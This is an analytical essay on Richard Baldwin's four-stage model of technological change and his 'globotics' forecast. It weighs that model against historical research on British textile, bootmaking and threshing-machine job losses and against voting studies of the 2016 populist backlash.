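# Richard Baldwin's four stages of technological change: transformation, upheaval, backlash, resolution

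## The four stages and the history they are drawn from

In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), the trade economist Richard Baldwin argued that great technological changes pass through four stages: transformation, upheaval, backlash and resolution. Baldwin founded VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, and moved in 2023 to IMD, a Swiss business school, after many years at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, according to IMD's *Richard Baldwin*. He drew the pattern from industrialisation and the later shift out of factory work in rich countries. He used it to warn that a third change, under way since about 2016, could turn office workers against the software and foreign competitors taking over their tasks.

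Globotics is Baldwin's word for globalisation and robotics acting together on service and professional jobs. The globalisation half is telemigration, in which people live in one country and work online in the offices of another, usually for lower pay. Baldwin told the American news programme The World (2019) that web development already worked this way, with coders and designers in several countries sharing a screen all day. He had also used telemigration himself, and *Machine learned*, Mark Gimein's review of the book in strategy+business, cites Baldwin's remark that VoxEU bought its editing abroad at a fraction of the Geneva price.

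The robotics half consists of white-collar robots, software that does office tasks once done only by people. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Baldwin gave the example of emailing his phone company to change his subscription for a trip. An employee used to open the email, work out what he wanted, and update separate subscription and billing databases. Software can now do all of this.

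### What moves a society from one stage to the next

Tuomo Alasoini defined the stages in a Finnish review, *Globotiikka myllertää työtä* (2020). Transformation starts when new technology makes a radically different way of producing things possible. Upheaval is the economic and social disruption that then spreads through the whole society. Backlash is the unrest and resistance that follow, much of which Alasoini considers reactionary. It can take the form of votes, protests, violence or restrictive laws. Resolution is a new institutional order, which lasts until another technology starts to unsettle it.

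In Baldwin's account, transformation becomes upheaval when jobs disappear faster than new ones replace them. Upheaval alone doesn't cause backlash, since many people lose jobs without rioting or changing their vote. In *Richard Baldwin* (2019), an interview with New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, he suggested that people must also feel the change is unfair. The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were angry that the machines let children replace craftsmen who had spent years learning a trade. Telemigrants could provoke the same anger, because they may work for less and without insurance or health care.

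Backlash also depends on who bears the cost of job losses. In the United States the displaced worker does, Baldwin told RNZ. Denmark lets firms hire and fire freely, but the state supports the displaced worker's income, retraining and, if necessary, move to another city. He told The World that this is one reason Danes accept automation and globalisation. Governments can therefore help prevent upheaval from leading to backlash.

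This is still a thin account of how people come to revolt. Wannaphong Durongkaveroj, who reviewed the book for the LSE, wanted more on how upheaval turns into violent protest, and pointed out that some demonstrations stay peaceful and that governments handle them very differently. The last stage is even less clear, because Baldwin uses "resolution" for two things, and a country could have either without the other. In his history, it is a political settlement that protects workers. In his chapter on the future, it is mostly a labour market that has adjusted, with people doing the more human and more local work that neither software nor telemigrants can do.

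### The Great Transformation

The first case is the Great Transformation, which moved people from farm to factory and from country to city, and made capital rather than land the main source of value. In *Globotics and Development*, Baldwin and Forslid (2020) credit the name to the social theorist Karl Polanyi, who explained the unrest of the period differently from Baldwin. Baldwin and Forslid date the automation from 1720, around the time the first commercially useful steam engines came into use, and the globalisation from 1820, when steam power was making it far cheaper to carry goods over long distances. Before then, according to the book, most people lived in the trap Thomas Malthus described, in which a new crop or field raised living standards only until the population grew to match.

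Baldwin begins his account of the upheaval with Catherine Spence, a migrant to nineteenth-century London who starved there with her baby. In this stage, people went hungry in the new cities and the gap between rich and poor widened. The backlash came very late. getAbstract's *The Globotics Upheaval*, a summary of the book, places the political movements that expressed it, communism and fascism, in the first half of the twentieth century, alongside the Great Depression. The resolution was what Baldwin calls New Deal capitalism, a market economy with strong protection for workers, and three prosperous decades followed.

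Welfare states were one of several causes of that ending. Two world wars had made labour scarce, and unions had grown stronger. Baldwin and Forslid add that the technology itself contributed, because mechanical power mainly gave better tools to people who worked with their hands. Those people earned less than average, so incomes became more equal as their productivity rose.

Gimein objected to the lesson Baldwin draws from the Spence story. He argued that the horrors of the period resulted from a political decision rather than from mass unemployment. The government abolished "outdoor relief", the old system under which local authorities handed out food and necessities, and replaced it with the much harsher new Poor Law. If he is right, the stages still occur in the same order, but the best-known suffering in Baldwin's first case is weak evidence about how fast jobs came and went. It would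 also mean that governments shape the upheaval from the start, as well as settling it at the end.

### The Services Transformation

The second case, the Services Transformation, began in the early 1970s, when industry's share of jobs peaked in many rich countries and workers started moving from factories to offices. Baldwin and Forslid date its automation to 1973, the year of the patent on the computer-on-a-chip. Chips let robot arms do many tasks that had needed human hands. Globalisation followed around 1990, once communications were good enough for a company to send some stages of production abroad and still coordinate the whole process.

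Know-how went abroad along with the work. The Canadian firm Bombardier taught a workforce in central Mexico to make tail sections for business jets, which Baldwin and Forslid think Mexico would have taken decades to master alone. Firms could now combine advanced technology with low wages, and factory workers in rich countries had to compete with that. The G7 group of large rich economies produced about two-thirds of world output in the late 1980s, and its share has since fallen to under half.

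Baldwin illustrates the change with the London Docklands, one of Britain's main trading hubs until it closed in 1981 and today a major financial centre. Jobs returned to the area, but for a different kind of worker. Baldwin and Forslid write that computers were good substitutes for manual workers but gave knowledge workers better tools. Inequality within rich countries, which mechanisation had eventually reduced, rose again to late nineteenth-century levels.

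Some of the distress may have come from slower economic growth. Growth in the advanced economies fell by about half around 1970, which would have hurt workers even without robots. Baldwin conceded to Knowledge at Wharton that nobody is completely sure why it fell.

Baldwin's example of the backlash is 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. According to Durongkaveroj's summary, Baldwin partly blames both results on mainstream politicians' failure to stop the loss of good jobs and the disruption of communities. Electoral research would have to establish whether lost jobs moved those votes. The resolution had not come by 2019, when Baldwin told The World that populism was "no way near over" and that people were still angry about the last wave of automation and globalisation.

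The table sets the two cases beside the third, with Baldwin and Forslid's starting dates.

| | Great Transformation | Services Transformation | Globotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in work | Farm to factory | Factory to office | Service jobs to sheltered service jobs |
| Automation begins | 1720 | 1973 | "2016?" |
| Globalisation begins | 1820 | 1990 | "2016?" |
| Backlash | First half of the 20th century | 2016 | No date |
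| From first automation to backlash | Roughly 200 years | 43 years | Unknown |
| Resolution | New Deal capitalism | None by 2019 | No date |

### The mismatch of speeds

Baldwin thinks the third transformation is the same kind of change as the others. People have been changing jobs because of technology for three centuries, he told Nelson (2019), in *Globots and telemigrants*, and he expects this round to end well too. The trouble is in the transition: "It's just a mismatch of speed." Displacement, the loss of existing jobs, moves at the pace of digital technology, and Baldwin adds that displacing workers is how AI companies hope to get rich. Replacement, the creation of new jobs, depends on people thinking of new things to do and still moves at its old pace. Baldwin (2022), in *Globalisation, Robotics and the Future of Work*, a set of slides, drew the two as separate curves. He expects the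 gap between them to open and then slowly close, whereas pessimists assume it lasts forever and optimists assume it closes at once.

Baldwin bases his case for the speed of displacement on four rules of thumb about digital technology, which Alasoini lists. Moore's law is that the number of transistors on a cheap chip doubles about every two years, and Gilder's law is that data transmission speeds grow three times as fast as computing power. Metcalfe's law is that a network's value to its members rises twice as fast as its membership. Varian's law is that digital components cost little or nothing, while combinations of them can be worth a great deal.

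Baldwin's favourite illustration is the phone. By his figures, a 2015 iPhone was 120 million times faster than the mainframe behind the 1969 moon landing, and the 2017 model was two and a half times faster again. Those two years added more raw speed than the previous forty-six. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes only processor speed. None of the four laws covers how quickly an insurance company can reorganise its claims department, so Baldwin must also assume that firms shed staff roughly as fast as machines improve.

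Baldwin gave RNZ a rough example of the mismatch. He said losing 100 million jobs over 20 years "won't be a problem", but it will be a big one if that many people have to change jobs within five or ten years. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten million jobs disappear in a country that creates 0.5 million new ones a year for the people who lost them.

- Spread over 40 years, the losses come to 0.25 million a year. New jobs can absorb all of them and no backlog forms.
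- Packed into 5 years, the losses come to 2 million a year. The country creates 2.5 million jobs in that time, so 7.5 million people are without work at the end of it. Clearing the backlog at 0.5 million a year takes 15 more years.

If *L* jobs vanish evenly over *T* years and *r* new ones can appear each year, the backlog at the end is *L* − *rT*, or zero if that is negative. With these figures, nobody is left waiting if the losses are spread over 20 years or more, although the total number of jobs lost is the same.

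The result depends just as much on *r*. If the country could create a million jobs a year, the five-year shock would leave 5 million people waiting for work, and the backlog would clear in 5 more years. Baldwin assumes replacement will be slow because it has been slow before. A critic should question that assumption, since a technology that makes so many tasks cheaper might also help people start new businesses faster.

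The example is also harsher than Baldwin's own forecast in one respect. He told Nelson that there would be no mass unemployment, because service workers are more flexible than factory workers were. He expects them to take worse jobs, and gave the example of paralegals becoming Uber drivers. On that view, the 7.5 million are people without a job as good as the one they lost, and most of them would never be counted as unemployed.

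### How good the analogy is

Laid out as an argument, the step from history to the present goes like this:

1. Steam power led to transformation, upheaval, backlash and resolution, in that order.
2. The computer chip led to the same sequence.
3. Both times, the upheaval came because displacement outran replacement.
4. Globotics displaces workers faster than steam or the chip did, while replacement keeps its old pace.
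5. So globotics will probably lead to upheaval and backlash, and eventually to a resolution.

Baldwin draws the four stages from two cases, which are very few for a pattern. The historical part of his book has exactly two chapters, according to the table of contents reproduced by the Czech book database obalkyknih.cz, although Diana, a blogger who summarised the book, described a cycle that has "played out multiple times throughout human history". The two cases are also not independent, because the factory workers who lost out after 1973 held the jobs, and often the protections, that the first transformation had created. Baldwin also chose both cases knowing how they had turned out. A fair test would start from a list of major technologies and count how many led to a backlash. Baldwin's dates make that difficult, because electricity and the car both fall inside a single transformation that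 began in 1720.

The second premise is only partly true even by Baldwin's account, because the Services Transformation has not yet reached its resolution. Baldwin's slides for a talk in Tokyo, *On automation, globalisation and the future of work* (2018), date its end to 2015, but that date marks the arrival of machine learning and telemigration, and it falls a year before the votes he counts as the backlash. Only one completed cycle therefore supports the claim that resolution follows backlash.

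The lag between technology and backlash also differs widely between the two cases. About two centuries separate the first steam engines from fascism, while 43 years separate the chip from Brexit. Baldwin could answer that technology now spreads faster, so the stages should be shorter. But the first lag also depends on what counts as backlash. It shrinks to about ninety years if the Luddites count, and Baldwin does mention them as people angry at an unfair technology. Over a period as long as 1720 to 1973, almost any country will have had a revolution or a war that could count as backlash.

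Baldwin gives no date for globotics. The 2018 slides end the current transformation at "???", and Gimein wrote of an upheaval that might come now or in the 2040s. Baldwin came closest to a deadline when he told Nelson that displacement would outstrip job creation "at least in the next few years". He also told The World that nobody knows exactly what the backlash will be against. A decade without upheaval would therefore not refute the forecast, and nearly any protest movement could be counted as confirming it.

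Baldwin's best defence is that he is warning about a mechanism and never claimed a law of history. The Graduate Institute's page for the book does state flatly that "The result will be a backlash." Baldwin was more careful. He told Knowledge at Wharton, "I am not predicting we are going to have a huge upheaval," and said only that one was "not at all unlikely". The abstract of a later talk, *The Globotics Upheaval* (Baldwin, 2020), says the transition "could be politically disruptive", and Baldwin and Forslid label everything they write about the third transformation as conjecture.

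On this reading, the argument barely depends on the first two premises. It requires only that jobs disappear faster than new ones replace them, and that the people affected in the meantime organise against whatever they blame. Researchers can look for both in employment records, surveys and votes without settling how many historical cycles there have been. Even a few past cases can justify a warning if the mechanism is plausible.

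Baldwin calls himself a pessimist in the short run and an optimist in the long run, but the mismatch of speeds mainly supports the pessimism. Although it implies that a backlog of displaced workers will eventually clear if displacement slows down, it gives no reason to expect good jobs at the end or a political settlement like the New Deal. For those, Baldwin relies on the precedent of the Great Transformation, when the technology itself helped by raising the productivity of worse-paid workers. He suggested to Nelson that AI could do something similar by letting people of average skill take on semi-professional work between nurse and doctor or paralegal and lawyer. Yet he and Forslid, writing within a year of that interview, expected globotics to widen inequality within countries.

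## Historical research on machines, lost jobs and unrest in Britain

Baldwin's first case depends on the claims that new machines in Britain destroyed jobs faster than the economy replaced them, and that these losses caused the unrest. Historians have argued about the first claim for more than a century, partly because Britain kept no national unemployment figures at the time. The Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr is among those who doubt that technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment. Recent research using census returns, parish surveys and old newspapers supports both claims in particular trades. It also shows harms that can't be explained by jobs disappearing faster than they were replaced.

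### Spinners, weavers and bootmakers

The largest known job loss was in hand spinning, the making of yarn at home on a wheel, which was probably Britain's biggest employment outside farming. About 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, worked as hand spinners in 1770, Ben Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in the journal Past & Present. Nearly all of them were women. Spinning machines, driven first by hand and later by water and steam, replaced them within a few decades. Output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

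With no unemployment figures, Schneider went through more than 200 written sources. The most useful were the travel surveys of the agricultural writer Arthur Young from around 1770 and the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to a royal commission on poor relief in 1834. Young had found plenty of work for women. In 1834, 34% of the parishes reported little or irregular work for them, and another 14% reported none. Schneider also compared places that appear in both sources. More than 40% of them had spinning around 1770, but none did by the 1830s, when half had little or irregular work for women.

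The parish answers are good evidence that women lacked work, but weaker evidence of the cause. Several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked, though population growth would also have left more women looking for work. Other causes are unlikely to explain the whole shortage, because the new machines directly created few factory jobs for women. In 1851 less than 1% of the population worked in factory jobs created directly by the machines, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Some former spinners must have found work elsewhere, but Schneider concludes that unemployment and underemployment remained widespread into at least the 1830s.

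This fits Baldwin's description of jobs disappearing faster than new ones replace them, but it lasted about sixty years. A woman who lost her spinning income at thirty would probably have died before new jobs caught up, so the economy's eventual adjustment would have made little difference to her.

Other workers suffered without losing their jobs. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) reports that handloom weavers' wages collapsed as power looms spread in the early nineteenth century. Real wages across Britain stayed roughly flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, even though the economy was booming. The centre draws the lesson for AI that new technology raises wages only if it creates new tasks or new demand in related industries and workers have enough power to claim a share. Baldwin's mechanism is based on the number of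 jobs, so it would not account for weavers who kept working but could no longer live on their earnings.

Bootmaking is harder to interpret because the main finding has changed. Schneider and Vipond (2023) reported in *The Past and Future of Work* that mechanisation destroyed about 150,000 English bootmaking jobs and created 142,000, but that workers in the old jobs did not move into the new ones. This seemed to show that people could be ruined even when new jobs almost replaced the lost ones. Hillary Vipond, an economic historian, has since revised that finding in a new abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), using more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911. The totals are almost the same, at 152,000 jobs lost and 144,000 gained, but she now finds that existing bootmakers rarely lost their jobs and that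 the old craft shrank because young men stopped entering it.

According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy boot leather in the late 1850s, and workers with the new equipment could make more than four times as much as hand workers. Boots became cheaper and people bought more of them. England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851 and still had 213,000 in 1911. Vipond told the newsletter that the slow pace of change mattered a lot because older workers could finish their careers in the old trade. She thinks a much faster change, which AI might bring, would make such a gentle adjustment harder.

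This supports Baldwin's point that speed matters. The national shortfall was only 8,000 jobs over sixty years, but that total hides a change in where the work was. Craft bootmakers had worked all over England, while nearly half of the new kinds of job were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. A boy who would once have followed his father into the trade now had to move to one of those counties or find other work.

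In the United States, the next generation may have lost substantial income. Cockriel estimates that the shoemakers most exposed to the new machinery lost the equivalent of 2.2 years of wages and that their children, who ended up in lower-paid occupations, lost 2.5. These figures come from a model of how people choose occupations, so they are less direct than Vipond's counts, but they suggest that a trade can protect its older members and still leave their families poorer.

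### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

None of this establishes that lost work caused unrest. The best evidence that it did comes from the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Farm workers and village craftsmen burned property, broke machines and attacked local authorities in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

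Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers had done this by hand with flails, earning up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) identified threshing machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from official farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6% in those with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with one or more.

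That comparison could understate the effect of machines on riots if farmers who feared a riot avoided buying them, or overstate it if some other feature of a parish encouraged both machines and riots. Economists address this by looking for an instrument, something that changes how many machines a place has but can't affect riots in any other way. It works a little like assigning machines by lottery, regardless of how angry the labourers are.

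Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to test whether threshing machines caused riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on the heavy, wet clay common in Britain. Parishes with more heavy soil therefore had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to the mood of their workers. If they also had fewer riots, the smaller number of machines is the likely explanation.

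They did have fewer riots, and the size of the effect follows from a division:

effect of one machine = change in riots ÷ change in machines

A parish with only heavy soil is expected to have about 0.22 fewer riots and about 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly 6.4 extra riots per machine.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The researchers recorded about 600 machines, which at that rate would account for some 3,800 riots, more than took place. The estimate is probably too high because they missed most of the machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had advertised one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect falls to around 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large given that the average parish had 0.3 riots.

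The method also fails if heavy soil affected riots through something other than machines. Caprettini and Voth checked for this and found that soil had no relation to unrest before 1830, to population density or to the share of people working in farming. It was also unrelated to spending on poor relief, although they had those figures for only 1,251 parishes. They don't claim that machines were the only cause. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest, and riots were more common near the Kent village where the first one broke out.

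The effect of the machines was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town as in the rest, probably because labourers near a town could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had once kept a cow or some sheep. These two results are more tentative, because the soil instrument was too weak to use on part of the sample and the researchers used simple correlations instead.

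This evidence supports Baldwin's account about as well as historical evidence can. Machines took away work, the people who had done it rebelled, and they rebelled less where they could find other jobs. But the timing doesn't fit his. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, farmers adopted it quickly after 1810, and the riots came about twenty years later, in 1830, compared with roughly 200 years in Baldwin's account of industrialisation. His one long cycle may have been many short ones, each in a particular trade and region.

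The size of a loss also doesn't predict the size of the revolt. The end of hand spinning is the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined, but Schneider mentions only attacks on some spinning machines in the 1770s and a 1780 proposal to tax them, far less unrest than the Swing riots. Caprettini and Voth stress that threshing was unusual because the losses came quickly, were concentrated in one region and fell on the largest group of workers in most counties. They write that unrest caused by technological unemployment "has so far been a rare event". Baldwin's account needs to explain why so many losses caused little unrest. Unfairness alone doesn't obviously explain it, since the spinners had as much reason to feel wronged as the threshers did.

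*Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an earlier version of the research, also claimed in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in the areas that had rioted. If this is true, a backlash can hold back the technology as well as express anger at it. The article published in 2020 leaves the claim out, so it is best treated as an open question.

### The Poor Law and the market

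The rival explanation is that governments and markets did more harm than machines did. Mark Gimein argued in strategy+business that the new Poor Law left the poor to choose between imprisonment and starvation. He added that governments facing economic change have sometimes dismantled the safety net when people most needed it.

The dates give Baldwin a good answer. Parliament passed the new Poor Law in 1834, after the Swing riots had ended and after parishes had told the commission that proposed the law about the lack of work for women, so the law can't have caused either. It could well have made life much worse for the same families afterwards, and it may explain a good deal of the later misery in London that Baldwin describes at the start of his history.

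Enclosure fits Baldwin's account less easily, because it was a political act, often authorised by Parliament, and it came before the machines. If threshing machines led to more riots where the commons had gone, then neither machines nor policy explains the unrest alone. A labourer without threshing work could get through a winter if he had a cow on the common, but losing both left him desperate. Baldwin can accept this, because he thinks the effect of lost jobs depends on how a country treats the people who lose them, and Gimein himself praises his call for a Danish-style safety net. Even so, enclosure supports the wider implication of Gimein's objection, that governments shape an upheaval from the start.

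In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that the damage came from trying to run a whole society through unregulated markets, including markets for labour and land, and that society then defends itself through laws, unions or other movements. He called this push and resistance the "double movement". Luban (2017), in *The Elusive Karl Polanyi*, points out that the title refers to a change still to come, in which democratic societies would bring markets under their control and arrive at socialism, rather than to industrialisation. Baldwin has taken the name for his first stage, nearly the opposite end of the process.

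The disagreement matters most for fascism, which Baldwin counts as part of the backlash against industrialisation. Machines play almost no part in Polanyi's explanation, which the sociologists Fred Block and Margaret Somers set out in Global Dialogue's *Polanyi's The Great Transformation at Seventy-Five* (2019). In this account, governments went back to the gold standard after the First World War, which tied their currencies to gold and forced them to hold down wages and public spending. People voted for unemployment benefits and decent pay, but governments refused in the name of austerity. Many lost faith in democracy, and fascist parties promised them the security that elected governments had withheld.

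Baldwin could reply that, as Luban notes, historians have rarely accepted Polanyi's version of English economic history, especially the enormous weight he gave to Speenhamland, a system of poor relief that began in 1795. Baldwin could also say that the two accounts overlap, because he pairs automation with globalisation in every transformation and so already includes the spread of markets. That is a fair point, but a policy of the 1920s is a much more convincing cause of fascism than steam engines that had been in use for two centuries. Baldwin's explanation fits 1830 well but fits poorly with the 1930s, the period he chose for his backlash.

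If displacement drives the backlash, slowing the technology down should help. But if Polanyi was right, a government could provoke a backlash even without new technology, by cutting support during an ordinary recession. Protection can also take ugly forms. Luban observes that Polanyi understood this well but never described a healthy version in much detail.

### Using the past as a guide

Schneider and Vipond also criticize how books like Baldwin's use economic history. Many recent books on the future of work include a chapter on it, usually just after the introduction, which Schneider and Vipond call "often merely a framing device". In the typical chapter, everyone is poor for thousands of years, then inventions arrive, some people lose their jobs, new jobs appear and most people are better off by the middle of the nineteenth century. They include Baldwin's book in this group, along with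 well-known works by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, Martin Ford and Daniel Susskind, but say he is one of the few who acknowledge short-term "frictions" from lost jobs. In an earlier draft, they cited the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey as an example of how to do this better.

The charge is partly unfair to Baldwin, whose account starts with a woman starving to death and goes through depression and dictatorship before conditions improve. But the "short-term" part of the criticism is fair, because he treats the harm as a transition, and the hand spinners' transition lasted longer than most working lives. Schneider and Vipond also cite research on American telephone operators, many of whom left work altogether or took worse-paid jobs after automatic switching arrived in the early twentieth century.

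They think the first Industrial Revolution may be the only real precedent for AI, because of its scale and because its inventors also set out to replace human labour. In their view, digital technology since 1970 has mostly helped workers rather than replaced them. If so, Baldwin's second case is a poor match for his prediction, leaving him only one good historical comparison. Baldwin would dispute this, since he holds that computers replaced manual workers while helping office workers.

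Their survey also cites the historian Alessandro Nuvolari, who argued that machine-breakers mainly wanted to steer factory owners away from machines that made skills worthless and imposed factory discipline, not to stop invention. On that view, resistance can be a rational way to bargain over how a technology is introduced, and a government can respond with concessions as well as troops. After the Swing riots, the government used soldiers and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but Caprettini and Voth note that a period of institutional reform followed.

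The same history is a reason to doubt that displacement must be fast. Sailing ships kept working long into the age of steam, and American factories still got much of their power from water at the end of the nineteenth century, because old methods often stayed good enough for decades after better ones appeared. Baldwin's forecast depends on offices abandoning their old methods much sooner than that.

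## Voting studies and country comparisons on the backlash of 2016

Baldwin's second case is easier to test than his first, because economists know where factory jobs disappeared and how those places voted afterwards. If he is right about 2016, the places and people that lost most to machines and imports should have moved furthest towards Trump, Brexit or Europe's radical right. Most research suggests they did. It is harder to tell how much of the backlash these losses explain, especially in countries that looked after their workers.

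### Chinese imports and American votes

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. The American factories that competed with China's were concentrated in certain areas, so some towns lost many jobs and others almost none. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measured how much Chinese competition grew in each industry and weighted each industry by its share of local jobs. Imports can also grow because American demand changes, so they used an instrumental variable to isolate the growth that came from China's rising capacity to export.

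Autor and colleagues then compared presidential votes in 3,107 counties. Between 2000 and 2016, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose by about 1 percentage point more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports than in one at the 25th. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly zero to two points, and they call their evidence as a whole "strong though not definitive".

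Nearly all of that gap, about 0.9 points, had opened by 2008, when the Republican candidate was John McCain, a supporter of free trade. Exposed districts also became more likely to elect conservative Republicans to Congress from 2010, and by 2016 the difference between a more and a less exposed district was 13.2 points. The reaction therefore started well before the year Baldwin gives for the backlash and didn't depend on a candidate who promised tariffs.

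In counties without a non-Hispanic white majority, the same shock pushed voters to the left. It raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points, mostly in place of a moderate Democrat. Job losses can explain why both groups of voters wanted change, but not why they moved in opposite directions.

### Robots and the radical right

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, did a similar comparison for industrial robots. They measured exposure by combining the growth of robots in each industry from 2011 to 2015 with the mix of jobs in 722 local labour markets, then compared it with the swing to the Republicans in 3,108 counties between 2012 and 2016. The swing differed by 1.3 points between counties at the same two levels of exposure as before. The difference drops to about 0.4 points after adjusting for education, race, unemployment, Chinese imports and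 other factors, and comparing counties only within the same state. In their preferred estimate, they predict a county's exposure from the industries it had in 1980, and the difference is about 0.9 points.

American industries in trouble may have both bought robots and angered their workers for other reasons. To address this problem, Frey and colleagues used robot adoption in ten European countries as a second instrument. With all the adjustments included, European adoption barely predicts American exposure, and the estimate is five times the preferred one, with a margin of error that includes zero. The case that robots caused the swing therefore depends mostly on the 1980 instrument.

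Both teams calculated that the shock they studied could have decided the election. Autor and colleagues estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if Chinese competition had grown half as much. Frey and colleagues found the same result if the number of robots had grown 95% less. Both can be right, because Trump won those three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, so almost anything that moved a few voters would have been enough. In the robot scenario, Clinton wins Pennsylvania, which she needs for the presidency, by a hundredth of a percentage point.

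Robots' share of the whole swing is a better guide to their importance. The average county moved nearly six points towards the Republicans between 2012 and 2016. On the preferred estimate, robots account for about one of those points, assuming that counties without new robots felt no effect. Comparisons between counties also miss anything that pushed the whole country the same way, such as the candidates, and they cannot show that the people who changed their vote were the ones who had lost work.

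In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each voter's exposure to robots from the jobs someone with the same background would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the voter's country was adopting robots. A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure because a machine operator who lost his job to a robot may now drive a van and look unaffected.

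Support for the radical right differed by 3.5 points between more and less exposed voters, again at the 75th and 25th percentiles, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. That is large, since only about 5% of the sample supported the radical right. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy, as Baldwin's account would predict. The main weakness is that exposure depends partly on skills and demographic traits, which also affect votes for other reasons. However, the result held after controlling for nativism, traditional values, threatened status and globalisation.

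Autor and colleagues cite earlier work by Colantone and Stanig, who found a similar pattern in Britain, where regions facing more Chinese competition voted more strongly for Brexit. Other researchers found larger gains for the far right in French and German regions with more exposure to low-wage imports.

### Immigration and culture

The main rival explanation is that these voters were reacting to immigration and cultural change. Danieli, Gidron and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing the Rise of the Populist Radical Right*, examined it with surveys of about 60,000 people in 22 European countries and the manifestos of the parties they could vote for. In simplified form, their model is:

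appeal of a party to a voter = sum over all issues of (weight the voter gives the issue × the party's position on it) + the party's general appeal

The weights depend on the voter's opinions and background, and on how much those affect the vote, which Danieli and colleagues call the voter's priorities. Priorities can change even when opinions don't. For example, someone who disliked immigration in 2005 might have chosen a party for its tax policy, then voted on immigration in 2018, even though his dislike of it had not changed.

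They changed one part of the model at a time from its 2005–2009 values to its 2017–2020 values and calculated how much of the radical right's rise each change produced.

| What changed | Share of the rise |
|---|---|
| Voters' priorities | 43.5% |
| Voters' opinions and demographics | 6.1% |
| Parties' positions | 1.0% |
| Unexplained, mainly the growth of new parties | 49.4% |

Europeans as a whole had hardly become more hostile to immigration. But many, especially older men who had no degree and didn't belong to a union, had started to vote on cultural issues and cared less about parties' economic positions. This fits poorly with Baldwin's account, since one might expect people angry about lost jobs to care more about economic policy.

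This doesn't refute Baldwin, because the model can't identify why priorities changed. Danieli and colleagues point out that a trade shock could have raised support for the radical right by changing those priorities. Autor and colleagues describe economic theories in which hard times can make people identify more strongly with their nation or ethnic group. Once politics centres on culture, those who lose from globalisation may want more protection from imports and less redistribution. That would also help explain why struggling Americans voted for a billionaire who promised tax cuts for the rich, a puzzle Baldwin himself raises.

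Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he suspected the decline of trade unions was another reason the anger went to the right. Later research by Anelli, covering 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, found that union density fell in regions with more exposure to robots, because jobs moved from traditionally unionised industries to less unionised ones. Automation may therefore have weakened the unions that once turned workers' anger into demands for better pay. Stanig also called the political change "multi-causal" and presented the robot study as evidence for one of its causes.

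Some of the people who join a backlash may not have lost anything yet. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) describes the far right's core supporters as people who think they have something to lose, not necessarily those at the bottom. A count of displaced workers, the group in Baldwin's mechanism, would miss them. His remarks about damaged communities also have less support. *The Cultural Origins of Populism* (2025), which compares cultural explanations across countries, found that community disintegration mattered only in specific cases.

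### Baldwin's explanation of American anger

Baldwin changed the emphasis of his account after Trump's tariffs of April 2025. In a column that month, *Why America is acting this way on trade*, he argued that every advanced economy had suffered the same shocks from automation and globalisation, but only the United States had failed to help its workers adjust. Roosevelt's New Deal had given Americans unemployment insurance, Social Security and legal unions. From the 1980s, Baldwin wrote, US governments paid for tax cuts by weakening that support while computers and offshoring were taking factory jobs. Other countries kept their "helping hand" policies, so their backlash was "greatly moderated" and tended to be about immigration rather than trade.

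In the column, Baldwin also calls the loss of factory jobs since the 1970s the "globotics shock". In 2019 he had treated that loss as the Services Transformation and used "globotics" only for the later threat to office work. Readers who miss the change could take the column as evidence that his forecast about AI has already come true.

Baldwin says Canadian-style social policy would help, but gives no Canadian figures on job losses, retraining or benefits. His evidence is mostly a list of American problems that he says no other rich country has on the same scale, including opioid addiction, school shootings, medical bankruptcies and rising suicide among less educated people. Canada would be a difficult comparison even with better figures. Its smaller economy depends heavily on trade with the United States, which gives Canadian politicians a strong reason to favour open markets regardless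 of how much help displaced workers get.

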